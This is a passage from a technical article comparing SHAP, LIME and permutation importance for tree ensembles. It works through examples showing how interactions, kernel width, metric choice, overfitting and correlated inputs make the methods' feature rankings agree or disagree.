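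A feature can also have a coefficient of zero even though the model uses it. Suppose age alone sets the risk at 0.10 in the youngest quarter, 0.30 in the two middle quarters and 0.50 in the oldest. For a patient in a middle quarter, LIME compares 0.30 with the average of the other three quarters, which is also 0.30, so the coefficient for age is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same cancellation in a linear model with ten features. Changing the number of bins from four to five put their example in the central bin on every feature and brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

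LIME explains a classifier's probabilities, so comparing it with SHAP's default log-odds values for an XGBoost classifier mixes two scales.

### What the kernel width changes

When the features' effects simply add up, the kernel width cancels out of the formula. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the same two researchers had shown that a badly chosen width could erase an important feature of a linear model, but that was a simplified version of LIME with a different way of measuring distance. In the default version, the width matters when features interact. A's coefficient in the three-input model is 0.24 at every width, while those of B and C move:

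| Kernel width | B and C, patient with three yes answers | B, patient whose C is no | C, patient whose C is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.048 | −0.352 |
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 0.151 | −0.249 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.229 | 0.171 | −0.229 |
| Very wide | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.200 |

For the patient with three yes answers, A ranks first at the default kernel width, but B and C rank above it at any width below 1.11. For the patient whose C is no, a narrow kernel shrinks B's coefficient towards zero, and zero is the effect of changing B for that patient alone.

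Changing the kernel width can also reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose B lowered the risk by 0.20 among people with the same C as the patient and raised it by 0.30 among people with a different C. B's coefficient would be −0.14 at a width of 0.5, zero at 1.11, 0.01 at the default and 0.05 with a very wide kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a reversal in a model trained on wine data, though it was not a tree ensemble.

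They advise keeping the kernel wide, partly because all coefficients shrink towards zero when it is very narrow. In the three-input model, the ridge penalty causes this shrinkage. At a width of 0.25, nearly all the weight falls on exact matches, the few remaining mismatches carry too little weight to offset the penalty, and A's coefficient drops from 0.24 to about 0.04. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the width as hard to tune, particularly when there are many features.

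Because the default width depends on the number of columns, even columns the model ignores affect the result. If we add 17 unused columns to the three-input table, the default width rises to 3.35 and B's coefficient for the patient with three yes answers falls from 0.229 to 0.204, even though the model and the patient are unchanged.

### Why two runs of LIME differ

The values above assume infinitely many copies. With 5,000, each coefficient in the three-input model has a standard error of about 0.003. B and C are exactly tied for the patient with three yes answers, so chance decides which ranks higher in a given run. A leads them by only 0.011, and with 500 copies B would overtake it in about one run in five. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. Using more copies reduces the error, but quadrupling their number only halves it.

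*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation on a random forest that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 5,000 copies per run, the feature rankings from two LIME runs on the same person had a median Spearman correlation of 0.944. The median was 0.997 for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples coalitions. The top three features were usually the same in both LIME runs, so the order changed mostly among lower-ranked features. Patel turned off LIME's binning in these runs, and the two methods had different computing budgets.

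Patel also tested how much LIME's explanation changed when the forest received ages rounded to a few values. In four of six versions, the coefficient for age changed no more than it did between two runs on unchanged data. An analyst who ran LIME once before and once after the rounding could have mistaken noise for an effect.

### Permutation importance step by step

In the permutation importance procedure that Wright and colleagues describe, the analyst computes the model's error on patients with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among those patients, and computes the same model's error again. The feature's importance is the new error minus the old one, or the new error divided by the old one. The analyst then restores the original values and repeats the process for the next feature. Software that uses scores where higher is better subtracts the score after shuffling from the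 original score.

Suppose the three-input model is perfect, so that every patient's recorded outcome equals the model's output and the original error is zero. Shuffling A changes its value for half the patients and changes their predictions by 0.24. With squared error, A's importance is 0.24²/2 = 0.0288. Shuffling B also changes its value for half the patients, but the prediction changes only if C is yes. A quarter of the predictions are then off by 0.40, so B's importance is 0.40²/4 = 0.04. C's importance is the same, so B and C both rank above A.

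The interaction between B and C contributes to the importance of both features, so these numbers are not shares of a total. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) relates permutation importance to the total index, a measure from the simulation literature of how much variance is left when every feature except one is held fixed. For a perfect model with independent features and squared error, the importance is twice that variance. The remaining variance is 0.0144 for A and 0.02 each for B and C. Half of B's 0.02 comes from its own average effect and half from its interaction with C, and C's 0.02 includes the same interaction. The three figures therefore add up to 0.0544, while the variance of the model's output is 0.0444.

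### The choice of metric

scikit-learn's documentation warns that permutation importance depends on the chosen score. In the three-input model, the metric decides which feature comes first. The table covers two kinds of outcome: a number equal to the model's output, and an illness that each patient gets with exactly the probability the model predicts.

| Outcome | Metric | A | B and C (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
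| Number | Mean squared error | 0.0288 | 0.04 |
| Number | Mean absolute error | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Ill or not | Mean squared error | 0.0288 | 0.04 |
| Ill or not | Log loss | 0.085 | 0.098 |
| Ill or not | Share classified correctly, cut-off 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Ill or not | Share classified correctly, cut-off 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Squared error favors B and C because shuffling them causes rarer but larger errors. Absolute error favors A because shuffling it causes smaller errors in twice as many patients. The share of patients classified correctly changes only when shuffling moves a patient's prediction across the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.6, the model flags only patients with three yes answers, so all three features are needed. At 0.2, it flags everyone whose A is yes, regardless of B and C, so A ranks first. A hospital that changed its treatment threshold would get a different ranking from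 the same model and the same patients.

Whether the analyst subtracts or divides matters less, because every feature has the same original error for a given model, so both versions rank the features in the same order. The ratio is undefined for a model with no error, and for a given rise in error it shrinks as the original error grows. In the illness example, the original squared error is 0.173, so a rise of 0.04 gives B a ratio of only 1.23. Ratios allow comparisons between outcomes on different scales. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) used ratios, dividing the shuffled error by the original error on the fifth of the data held back from training.

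### Training data or held-out data

A sufficiently deep tree can memorize every training patient's outcome by record number, even if the outcome is as random as a coin toss. Its squared error on the training data is then zero. Shuffling the record numbers gives each patient another patient's outcome, which is wrong half the time, so the error rises to 0.5. For new patients, the error is 0.5 before and after the shuffle. The permutation importance of the record number is therefore 0.5 on the training data and zero on held-out data.

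Both figures describe the same fitted model, but the training figure shows what the model memorized and the held-out figure what helps it predict for new patients. Wright and colleagues usually prefer test data for this reason. Comparing the two figures is also useful because, according to scikit-learn's documentation, features that are important only on the training data might be causing the model to overfit.

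Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the training patients, so those patients can serve as held-out data for that tree. Breiman's original version of permutation importance shuffles the feature's values among these left-out patients, separately for each tree.

### How many shuffles, and how many patients

Each shuffle is random, so the importance varies slightly from one shuffle to the next. scikit-learn's function averages five shuffles by default (source code in Debian's *_permutation_importance.py*). scikit-learn's documentation gives an example with diabetes data and 30 shuffles, in which a blood measurement scored 0.204 (standard deviation between shuffles 0.050) and body mass index scored 0.176 (0.048). If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, body mass index would have scored higher than the blood measurement in about a third of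 comparisons using one shuffle, 18% using five and about 1% using 30.

Repeating the shuffle removes only the noise from shuffling. The test patients are also a sample, and more shuffles can't correct for an unusual sample. If only 40 out of 100 test patients in the three-input example have a yes for C, instead of the expected 50, B's importance averages about 0.032 instead of 0.04. The standard deviations in scikit-learn's example don't include this uncertainty from sampling patients.

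*FORTE* (2026) tested whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on more rows or more shuffles, using large recommendation models with 381 groups of features. Shuffling 150,000 rows once gave rankings closer to a reference ranking from 1.5 million rows than shuffling 15,000 rows ten times did. The Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.11 to 0.28 higher, depending on the metric and on what the model predicted. The reference also came from a single shuffle, so it is itself an estimate, though a better one. A hospital with only a few hundred test patients can't add rows, but more shuffles are still worthwhile there.

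### Why permutation importance can't explain one patient

B's importance of 0.04 is an average over two groups. Shuffling B adds an average of 0.08 to the squared error for patients whose C is yes and nothing for those whose C is no. You can't tell from the 0.04 which group a patient belongs to.

Recording the change in error for each patient separately would not produce a usable explanation. It requires the patient's true outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. The change in error also depends on luck as well as on what the model does. Suppose a patient with three yes answers and a predicted risk of 0.74 stays healthy. If shuffling changes this patient's A from yes to no, the prediction falls to 0.50 and the squared error drops from 0.55 to 0.25. A's importance for this patient is then negative, although the model used A as it should.

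### From LIME coefficients to a global ranking

Analysts can get a global ranking from LIME by averaging the absolute coefficients over many patients, as they do with SHAP values. In the three-input model, A's coefficient is either 0.24 or −0.24 for each patient, so its absolute value averages 0.24. B's absolute coefficient is 0.229 for the half of patients whose C is yes and 0.171 for the rest, so it averages 0.20, as does C's. A therefore ranks first, as it does by mean absolute SHAP, but it ranks last by permutation importance with squared error.

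Averaging the coefficients assumes that they are in comparable units. They are when binning is on, because each coefficient is a difference in the model's output between one bin and the others. When binning is off, as in Patel's main runs, a numeric feature's coefficient is a slope per standard deviation, while a categorical feature's coefficient is still the difference in output between matching and not matching the category of the row being explained.

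Averaging LIME's coefficients across patients also assumes that the linear model fits about equally well for every patient, because a plain average counts coefficients from a poor fit as much as those from a good one. In Patel's study, the linear model explained a median of 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs, and less than half of it in 20.3% of explanations. Switching LIME's binning back on raised the median only to about 62%.

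Taking absolute values also prevents sampling errors from cancelling. If we add an unused fourth column to the three-input table, its true coefficient is zero, but each run returns a small positive or negative number. Its mean absolute coefficient is about 0.002 with 5,000 copies per patient and about 0.007 with 500, and averaging over more patients does not bring it closer to zero. This error hardly matters next to a score of 0.20, but in a table with dozens of weak features it can determine the order of the lower half.

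Finally, LIME can limit each explanation to a fixed number of features. If an analyst asks for the top five and counts the omitted features as zero, a feature that ranks sixth for every patient gets a global score of zero. A feature that matters greatly to the predictions for a few patients and not at all to the rest would rank above it.

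## When the three methods must agree and when they must differ

In the three-input model, risk = 0.10 + 0.24A + 0.40BC, the methods give these scores:

| What the scores describe | Method | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A |
| Whole model | Mean absolute LIME coefficient | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A |
| Whole model | Permutation importance, squared error | 0.0288 | 0.04 | 0.04 | B and C |
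| Patient with A, B and C all yes | SHAP | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | B and C |
| Patient with A, B and C all yes | LIME | 0.24 | 0.229 | 0.229 | A |
| Patient with A and B yes, C no | SHAP | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.15 | C |
| Patient with A and B yes, C no | LIME | 0.24 | 0.171 | −0.229 | A |

For the whole model, SHAP ranks A first and permutation importance ranks it last. For both patients, SHAP and LIME rank different features first. These disagreements arise because the methods treat the interaction between B and C differently. The inputs are independent and the arithmetic is exact, so neither correlation nor sampling noise can explain the disagreements, and none of the results is an error.

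### Separate effects and interactions

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, explain such conflicts by rewriting the model as a sum of terms, a technique called functional decomposition:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average prediction over the background rows. The term fᵢ is the change from that average when feature i takes the patient's value and all other features come from the background. The term fᵢⱼ is what features i and j contribute jointly beyond fᵢ and fⱼ, and the terms for larger groups follow the same pattern.

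For the patient with three yes answers, A's term is 0.12, and B's and C's terms are 0.10 each. Knowing both B and C raises the expected risk by 0.30. Their separate terms account for 0.20 of that, and the interaction term accounts for the other 0.10. For other patients, only the signs of the terms change. The interaction term is +0.10 when B and C have the same answer and −0.10 when they differ.

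SHAP splits this 0.10 equally between B and C, while permutation importance credits each of them with the whole interaction. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call these "partial" and "full" effects. A "pure" effect leaves interactions out, as in a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value of one feature. Squaring each kind of effect and averaging over patients gives:

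| Share of the interaction | Corresponding measure | A | B and C (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of the partial dependence plot | 0.0144 | 0.0100 |
| Half | Mean squared SHAP | 0.0144 | 0.0125 |
| Whole | Half the permutation importance | 0.0144 | 0.0200 |

If a method assigns B a share s of the interaction, B's score is 0.01 + 0.01s². B ranks above A when s exceeds 0.66, so it does if the method assigns it the whole interaction but not if it assigns it half.

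LIME doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because, as Fumagalli and colleagues note, it weights copies by distance. Its share can still be calculated easily for yes/no inputs that are "yes" half the time. For these inputs, half of a LIME coefficient is on the same scale as a SHAP value, because the average lies midway between the outputs for yes and no. If w is the weight for one mismatch, copies that match the patient on C make up a weighted share of 1/(1 + w). The interaction pushes B's effect in opposite directions in the matching and non-matching copies, so only (1 − w)/(1 + w) of the interaction remains after averaging. At the default kernel width, w is 0.744 and the remaining share is 0.147.

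For the patient with three yes answers, B's score is therefore 0.10 + 0.147 × 0.10 = 0.115 with LIME and 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 with SHAP. A's score is 0.12 with both, so A ranks above B with LIME and below B with SHAP. With 20 columns of this kind, LIME's default share falls to 0.02, so its coefficients barely reflect interactions between two features.

The gap can be much wider than in this model. Laberge and colleagues use a model that outputs x₀ when x₁ is at least zero and x₂ otherwise, with all inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. x₁ acts as a switch between the other two inputs, and its pure effect is zero because they have the same average. Its mean squared SHAP value is 0.042, while x₀ and x₂ each have 0.104. Its full effect is 0.167, the same as theirs. Depending on the measure, x₁ is therefore irrelevant, third or joint first. A tree can easily produce such a switch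 by splitting on one feature near the root and then on different features in each branch.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in an XGBoost model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mostly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

### What changes when effects simply add up

A model without interactions is called additive. It has no interaction terms to share out, so feature i's SHAP value is simply fᵢ(xᵢ), and its mean squared SHAP value is the variance of fᵢ. Shuffling the feature replaces fᵢ(xᵢ) with the value for a random other patient. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. If the model's errors are pure noise, permutation importance with squared error is therefore

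2 Var(fᵢ) = 2 × mean squared SHAP

for every feature, and the two rankings must match. Linear models are a special case. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that, for standardized features, permutation importance ranks them by their squared coefficients.

This guarantee requires squared SHAP values, which Laberge and colleagues chose because they make the analysis easier. The standard SHAP chart averages absolute values instead, and that alone can reverse a ranking. The earlier example, which involves no interaction, has a rare condition with a large effect and a common one with a small effect. The common condition ranks just ahead by mean absolute SHAP, but the rare one ranks far ahead by permutation importance (0.00495 against 0.0002).

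LIME and SHAP can also order a patient's features differently in an additive model. Suppose 90% of patients have a symptom that adds 0.20 to the risk, 10% have a disease that adds 0.10, and the two are independent. A patient with both gets these scores:

| Method | Symptom | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.10 |

SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, who probably has the symptom too, while LIME compares copies of the patient that have the symptom with copies that don't. For an additive model, LIME's coefficient is roughly the average SHAP value in the patient's bin or category divided by 1 − p, where p is the share of rows in that bin or category. For numeric features cut at their quartiles, p is a quarter, so dividing by 1 − p doesn't change their ranking. A category's share can be much larger or smaller, so the ranking can change when numeric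 and categorical features are mixed.

Few tree ensembles are additive over a whole data set, but they may be nearly additive in parts of it. Laberge and colleagues propose dividing the data into regions where interactions are weak and explaining each region separately, which reduced disagreement in their tests on forests and boosted trees. In the three-input model, splitting the patients by C makes the model additive in each region. Where C is yes, the risk is 0.10 + 0.24A + 0.40B, and all three methods rank B above A. Where C is no, the risk is 0.10 + 0.24A, and only A gets a nonzero score. The analyst now has two rankings instead of one, and neither includes C, which is constant within each region.

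### Why matching ranks don't rule out interactions

Agreement between the methods does not show that a model is additive, even though additive models produce it. The three-input model has an interaction term as large as B's own term. Yet with mean absolute error instead of squared error, its permutation importances are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.10, the same as its mean absolute SHAP values.

Laberge and colleagues proved results about the numerical distance between explanations of individual rows. They offer no guarantee for rankings, which they describe as extremely difficult to analyse. With independent inputs, an interaction among m features adds its variance times (m − 1)²/m to the squared distance between the SHAP values and the full effects. In the three-input model, the interaction adds 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. The distance is zero only if the model has no interactions, but it can't be computed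 from a ranking alone.

The theory also assumes that every method uses the same background data. If two analysts use different background data, they can get different rankings even from an additive model, so their disagreement is not evidence of an interaction.

The permutation measure in the theory differs slightly from the one analysts use. Laberge and colleagues replace the true outcomes with the model's own predictions, so their version measures changes in output. They justify this by assuming that the model's errors are random noise unrelated to the features, which is not true of overfitted models.

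### Output against accuracy

Suppose an illness depends only on A. It affects 30% of patients whose A is no and 46% of those whose A is yes. In the training sample, by chance, the illness was also 20 percentage points more common among patients admitted on even dates. The trees learned this pattern, and the fitted model is

risk = 0.20 + 0.16A + 0.20E

where E is 1 for an even date. Both inputs are independent and "yes" half the time.

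| Measure | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, training or held-out patients | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance, training patients | 0.0128 | 0.02 |
| Permutation importance, held-out patients | 0.0128 | 0 |

SHAP correctly ranks the admission date first for its effect on the model's output, which changes by 0.20 with the date. Permutation importance on held-out patients correctly shows that the date does not improve accuracy. The two results would still conflict if SHAP were computed on held-out patients, because SHAP values are calculated without the outcomes.

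Such accidents are common in small samples. With 100 training patients, half of them admitted on even dates, a gap of 20 points or more arises by chance about 4% of the time. A table with 50 useless yes/no columns would contain about two gaps of that size, and a tree-growing algorithm searches for such gaps.

For an additive model and squared error, one formula covers both data sets:

permutation importance = 2 Var(fᵢ) + 2 Cov(fᵢ, outcome − prediction)

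The first part measures how much the feature moves the output, and the second adjusts for whether that movement improves the predictions. Among the training patients, the model's errors are unrelated to the date, so the covariance is zero and the importance is 0.02. Among new patients, the prediction still includes the date's term but the outcome doesn't, so the errors contain that term with its sign reversed. The covariance is then −Var(fᵢ), and the two parts cancel, so the importance is zero.

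*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows the same conflict in a random forest trained on the passengers of the *Titanic*. SHAP gave importance to the passenger ID, an arbitrary number, but permutation importance did not, because it used passengers that each tree had not seen in training. The paper also tests a correction that multiplies each SHAP value by the passenger's outcome before averaging, which removed the ID's spurious importance for unseen passengers. In the admission-date example, the correction gives the date an average of zero on held-out patients, because the date's SHAP values are unrelated to who falls ill, while A keeps an average of 0.0064.

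*Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) used simulated data in which three features had nothing to do with the outcome, and found that SHAP still gave them importance in an XGBoost model. This is a failure if the aim is to find the features that generated the data. But if XGBoost had fitted noise in those features, the scores correctly described the model's output.

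### What the impossibility theorems cover

SHAP values that are correct in this sense can still mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the score it would get if its term were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions. LIME is not complete, and permutation importance doesn't score individual predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to either.

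Suppose a user wants to know whether a patient's predicted risk would rise or fall if the patient were slightly older, and has only the feature's score to go on. For any decision rule based on that score, the theorem shows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst cases over all the models the user considers possible. A rule that always detects a rising risk with at least 80% probability can have a specificity of at most 20%. Someone who ignored the score and guessed "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well.

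The proof works because the score also depends on the model's output far from the patient. Whatever the output is near the patient, one can adjust it elsewhere until the average, and therefore the score, takes any desired value.

As stated, the theorem does not cover tree ensembles. It requires the class of possible models to include functions that are continuous and piecewise linear outside the patient's neighbourhood. A tree ensemble's output is a step function, which is continuous only if it is constant. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily satisfy their condition, and they tested only neural networks. In those experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing on almost every task, while LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data.

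The construction behind the proof does work with steps, however. Here are two trees that use only age, each with four leaves:

| Age | Share of background rows | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 62 | 14% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 62 to 65 | 6% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Under 55 or over 65 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Both trees have an average output of 0.20, so a 60-year-old gets a SHAP value of +0.10 from either. Three years later, the predicted risk would rise to 0.50 in the first tree and fall to 0.10 in the second. Inferring the direction of change from a positive SHAP value is therefore unsafe for trees in general, but this example doesn't show how often the inference fails for ensembles trained on real data.

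*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem that covers trees. It compares all the models that would give the patient the same prediction with the subset that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is "informative" if the subset is less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. For trees of unlimited depth, interventional SHAP is not informative. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using tiny leaves that avoid all such inputs, so knowing the SHAP values doesn't restrict the tree's outputs elsewhere.

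The same is true of additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. So even when SHAP and permutation importance are guaranteed to agree, one patient's scores may give almost no information about what the model would predict for other patients.

For decision trees of any fixed maximum depth, SHAP becomes informative once the sample used to measure complexity is large enough. This result applies to an ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, because some single tree at most 3,000 tests deep computes the same function. But SHAP counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount, and with a maximum depth of 3,000 the guarantee may be very weak.

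Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering what-if questions by querying the model directly. Their guarantee for this approach assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, which tree ensembles violate because their output is a step function. But when only one feature changes, a tree ensemble's output stays constant between that feature's cut-offs, so an easier way to get the exact answer for a patient is to run the model once in each interval.

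### Three ways to read a disagreement

Laberge and colleagues argue that SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence are trustworthy only when they agree, because interactions among many features are hard to interpret. They are right that a single score per feature hides something when interactions are strong. But their rule is too strict, because it would discard all the rankings of the three-input model, although each is a correct answer to a definite question. It is also too lenient, because it would accept the two rankings that match under absolute error despite the interaction. More usefully, they advise analysts who explain the whole data set at once to show the methods side by side, so that disagreements can reveal possible interactions.

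Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same definition of an absent feature, the same baseline and the same way of perturbing the data. The example of the patient with the symptom and the disease supports this principle. SHAP and LIME disagreed there because they made different comparisons, so nobody could infer an interaction from their disagreement. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns how little one method's scores reveal, though Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that methods must disagree.

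Their principle is also compatible with the result of Laberge and colleagues, whose methods all replace absent features with values from the same background and differ only in how they credit interactions. Taken literally, though, the principle goes too far, because changing one setting on purpose can be very informative. For example, comparing permutation importance on training patients with permutation importance on held-out patients exposed the admission date.

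The third view is that the methods answer different questions and belong together. Fumagalli and colleagues support it with a guide that asks analysts to decide four things before choosing a method:

- whether to explain one prediction or the whole model
- whether to score single features, groups or interactions
- how far the explanation should reflect the distribution of the data
- how much of the higher-order interactions to include

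They also separate measures of output from measures of accuracy. This view fits the worked examples best, but it can become an excuse. Unless the analyst can identify which difference in what the methods measure produced the conflict, saying that they measure different things would account for a coding error or a noisy LIME run as easily as a real interaction.

Some analysts instead pick one method as the standard. *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, by Wang, Mao and colleagues, treats the permutation ranking as ground truth and chooses the version of SHAP that matches it better. For a LightGBM ensemble that predicts which employees will leave, this was interventional rather than path-dependent SHAP. Satisfaction with the work environment ranked second by permutation importance, third by interventional SHAP and 27th of 52 by path-dependent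 SHAP. But the top-ten lists give little support for the choice, since interventional SHAP shared four features with the permutation list and path-dependent SHAP shared three. The permutation list also included the employee number, which is a reason to doubt it as ground truth. Matching permutation importance, which measures accuracy, is not a good reason to prefer interventional SHAP, though there are good reasons to prefer it when the question is about the fitted model.

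Two extra calculations can show which cause is responsible if the inputs are roughly independent, since correlated inputs blur the distinction. The first is permutation importance with squared error, using the model's own predictions in place of the outcomes. The analyst compares it with twice the mean squared interventional SHAP value, computed on the same rows and output scale. Apart from sampling noise, any gap comes from interactions. For B in the three-input model, the figures are 0.04 and 0.025. For the admission date, both are 0.02, so no interaction is involved. The second is permutation importance with the true outcomes of held-out patients. For the admission date, this drops from 0.02 to zero, so the cause is overfitting.

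## Correlated inputs and errors the methods share

The checks for interactions and overfitting assume roughly independent inputs, which are rare in real tabular data. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, give a loan's size and its monthly repayment as an example of correlated inputs. When inputs are correlated, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence of which features the model relies on. Interventional SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all run the model on combinations of values that may never occur together, and the model's output on those combinations can distort all three scores in the same direction.

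### One measurement in two columns

Suppose the table for the three-input model gains a column D that is an exact copy of A. A random forest can't tell the two apart. They tie whenever a tree considers both for a split, and once the tree has split on one, the other is constant within each branch and adds nothing. If the software breaks ties at random, the forest uses A and D about equally, and its output is

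risk = 0.10 + 0.12A + 0.12D + 0.40BC

Because D always equals A, every patient gets the same risk as before. The scores change, however:

| Score | A, before the copy | A and D (each), after | B and C (each), after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute LIME coefficient | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.0288 | 0.0072 | 0.04 |
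| SHAP, patient with all yes answers | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LIME, patient with all yes answers | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.222 |

(With a fourth column, LIME's default kernel width rises from 1.30 to 1.50, so B's and C's coefficients for this patient drop slightly, from 0.229 to 0.222.)

Adding the copy made the methods agree without changing any patient's prediction. Before, SHAP and LIME ranked A first for the whole model, and permutation importance ranked it last. Now all three rank A and D below B and C. SHAP and LIME also disagreed before about the patient with all yes answers, and now they agree.

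Changing A alone now moves the risk by 0.12 instead of 0.24. SHAP and LIME scores are proportional to that change, so they halve, while permutation importance with squared error falls to a quarter. If ten identical columns shared the effect equally, each would have a tenth of A's original SHAP value and a hundredth of its permutation importance.

Each score correctly describes what the model would do if someone changed A and left D alone. But a doctor probably wants to know how much the model relies on the measurement that both columns record, and all three scores are too low for that. Shuffling A and D together, so that each patient receives both values from the same other patient, gives a permutation importance of 0.0288, four times that of either column shuffled alone. Their SHAP values add up to 0.12 in absolute size, again more than the 0.10 for each of B and C.

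### Why shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

In the copied table, shuffling A gives half the patients an A that contradicts their D. Interventional SHAP creates the same contradiction when it keeps a patient's A and takes D from a background row, and so does LIME when it draws each column separately. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data has no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate.

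The outermost leaves of a tree extend to the edges of the feature space, including regions with no training rows. The tree's prediction in such a region is therefore the average outcome of training rows elsewhere in the same leaf, and which rows those are depends on the feature the tree happened to split on.

In this example, an ensemble averages two trees, and the outcome equals x₁. The features x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1 and almost always have nearly the same value. One tree splits x₁ at 0.5 and has leaf values of 0.25 and 0.75. The other splits x₂ at 0.5 and has nearly the same leaf values, because x₂ is so close to x₁. For a real row with both features at 0.9, both trees predict 0.75. If shuffling changes x₂ to 0.1, the second tree predicts 0.25 and the average falls to 0.50. The error grows, so x₂ receives permutation importance although the outcome doesn't depend on it. For the original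 row, SHAP gives each feature +0.125 and LIME gives each about +0.167, so x₂ matters about as much as x₁ by all three methods.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with forests trained on 200 rows, in which two features had a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome depended only on x₁ and a little noise. The forests' output followed x₁ where there were data, but it also changed with x₂ in the empty corners of the feature space. Many of the rows that permutation importance used fell in those corners.

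One simulation used ten features with known linear effects. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When two of the features with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance on forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed correct because a linear model extrapolates correctly to regions without data when the true relationship is linear. More data removed the inflated importance when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

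Correlation raised the scores in the simulation, where each feature has its own effect and the trees also use each as a stand-in for the other. The copied column lowered the scores because it divides one effect between two columns. An analyst who knows only that two features are correlated therefore can't tell whether to adjust their scores up or down.

Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings against the process that generated the data, so a ranking that is wrong in their experiments may still describe the forest correctly. A forest that splits on x₂ does respond to x₂. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, separate two sources of the inflated importance of correlated features. Trees tend to choose these features as they grow, which is a fact about the model. Unrestricted shuffling then inflates their importance further, which is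 an effect of the importance method.

Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because it evaluates the model close to real data. That reason is doubtful for LIME's default tabular version, which samples each column separately and gives even the rows least similar to the one being explained 41% of the weight of an exact match. Rows with contradictory values therefore have considerable influence on its coefficients.

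### Two methods with the same error

Comparing SHAP with permutation importance exposes fewer of their errors when both methods err in the same direction. Zhu and Apley (2025) give an example in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They generated 10,000 rows from a formula in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ have equally strong separate effects, but an interaction between x₁ and x₂ makes those two more important overall than x₃. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9. Three kinds of model each explained about 97% of the variation in cross-validation.

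The table gives the root mean square of the SHAP values and the square roots of the permutation importances. The row for the true formula shows what the methods would give if they could be applied to the formula itself.

| Model | SHAP: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Permutation: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 |
| Neural network | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
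| Boosted trees | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

Both methods scored x₂ too low and x₃ too high for both tree ensembles. For the forest, both ranked x₃ above x₂, the reverse of the true order, so someone who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted a wrong ranking.

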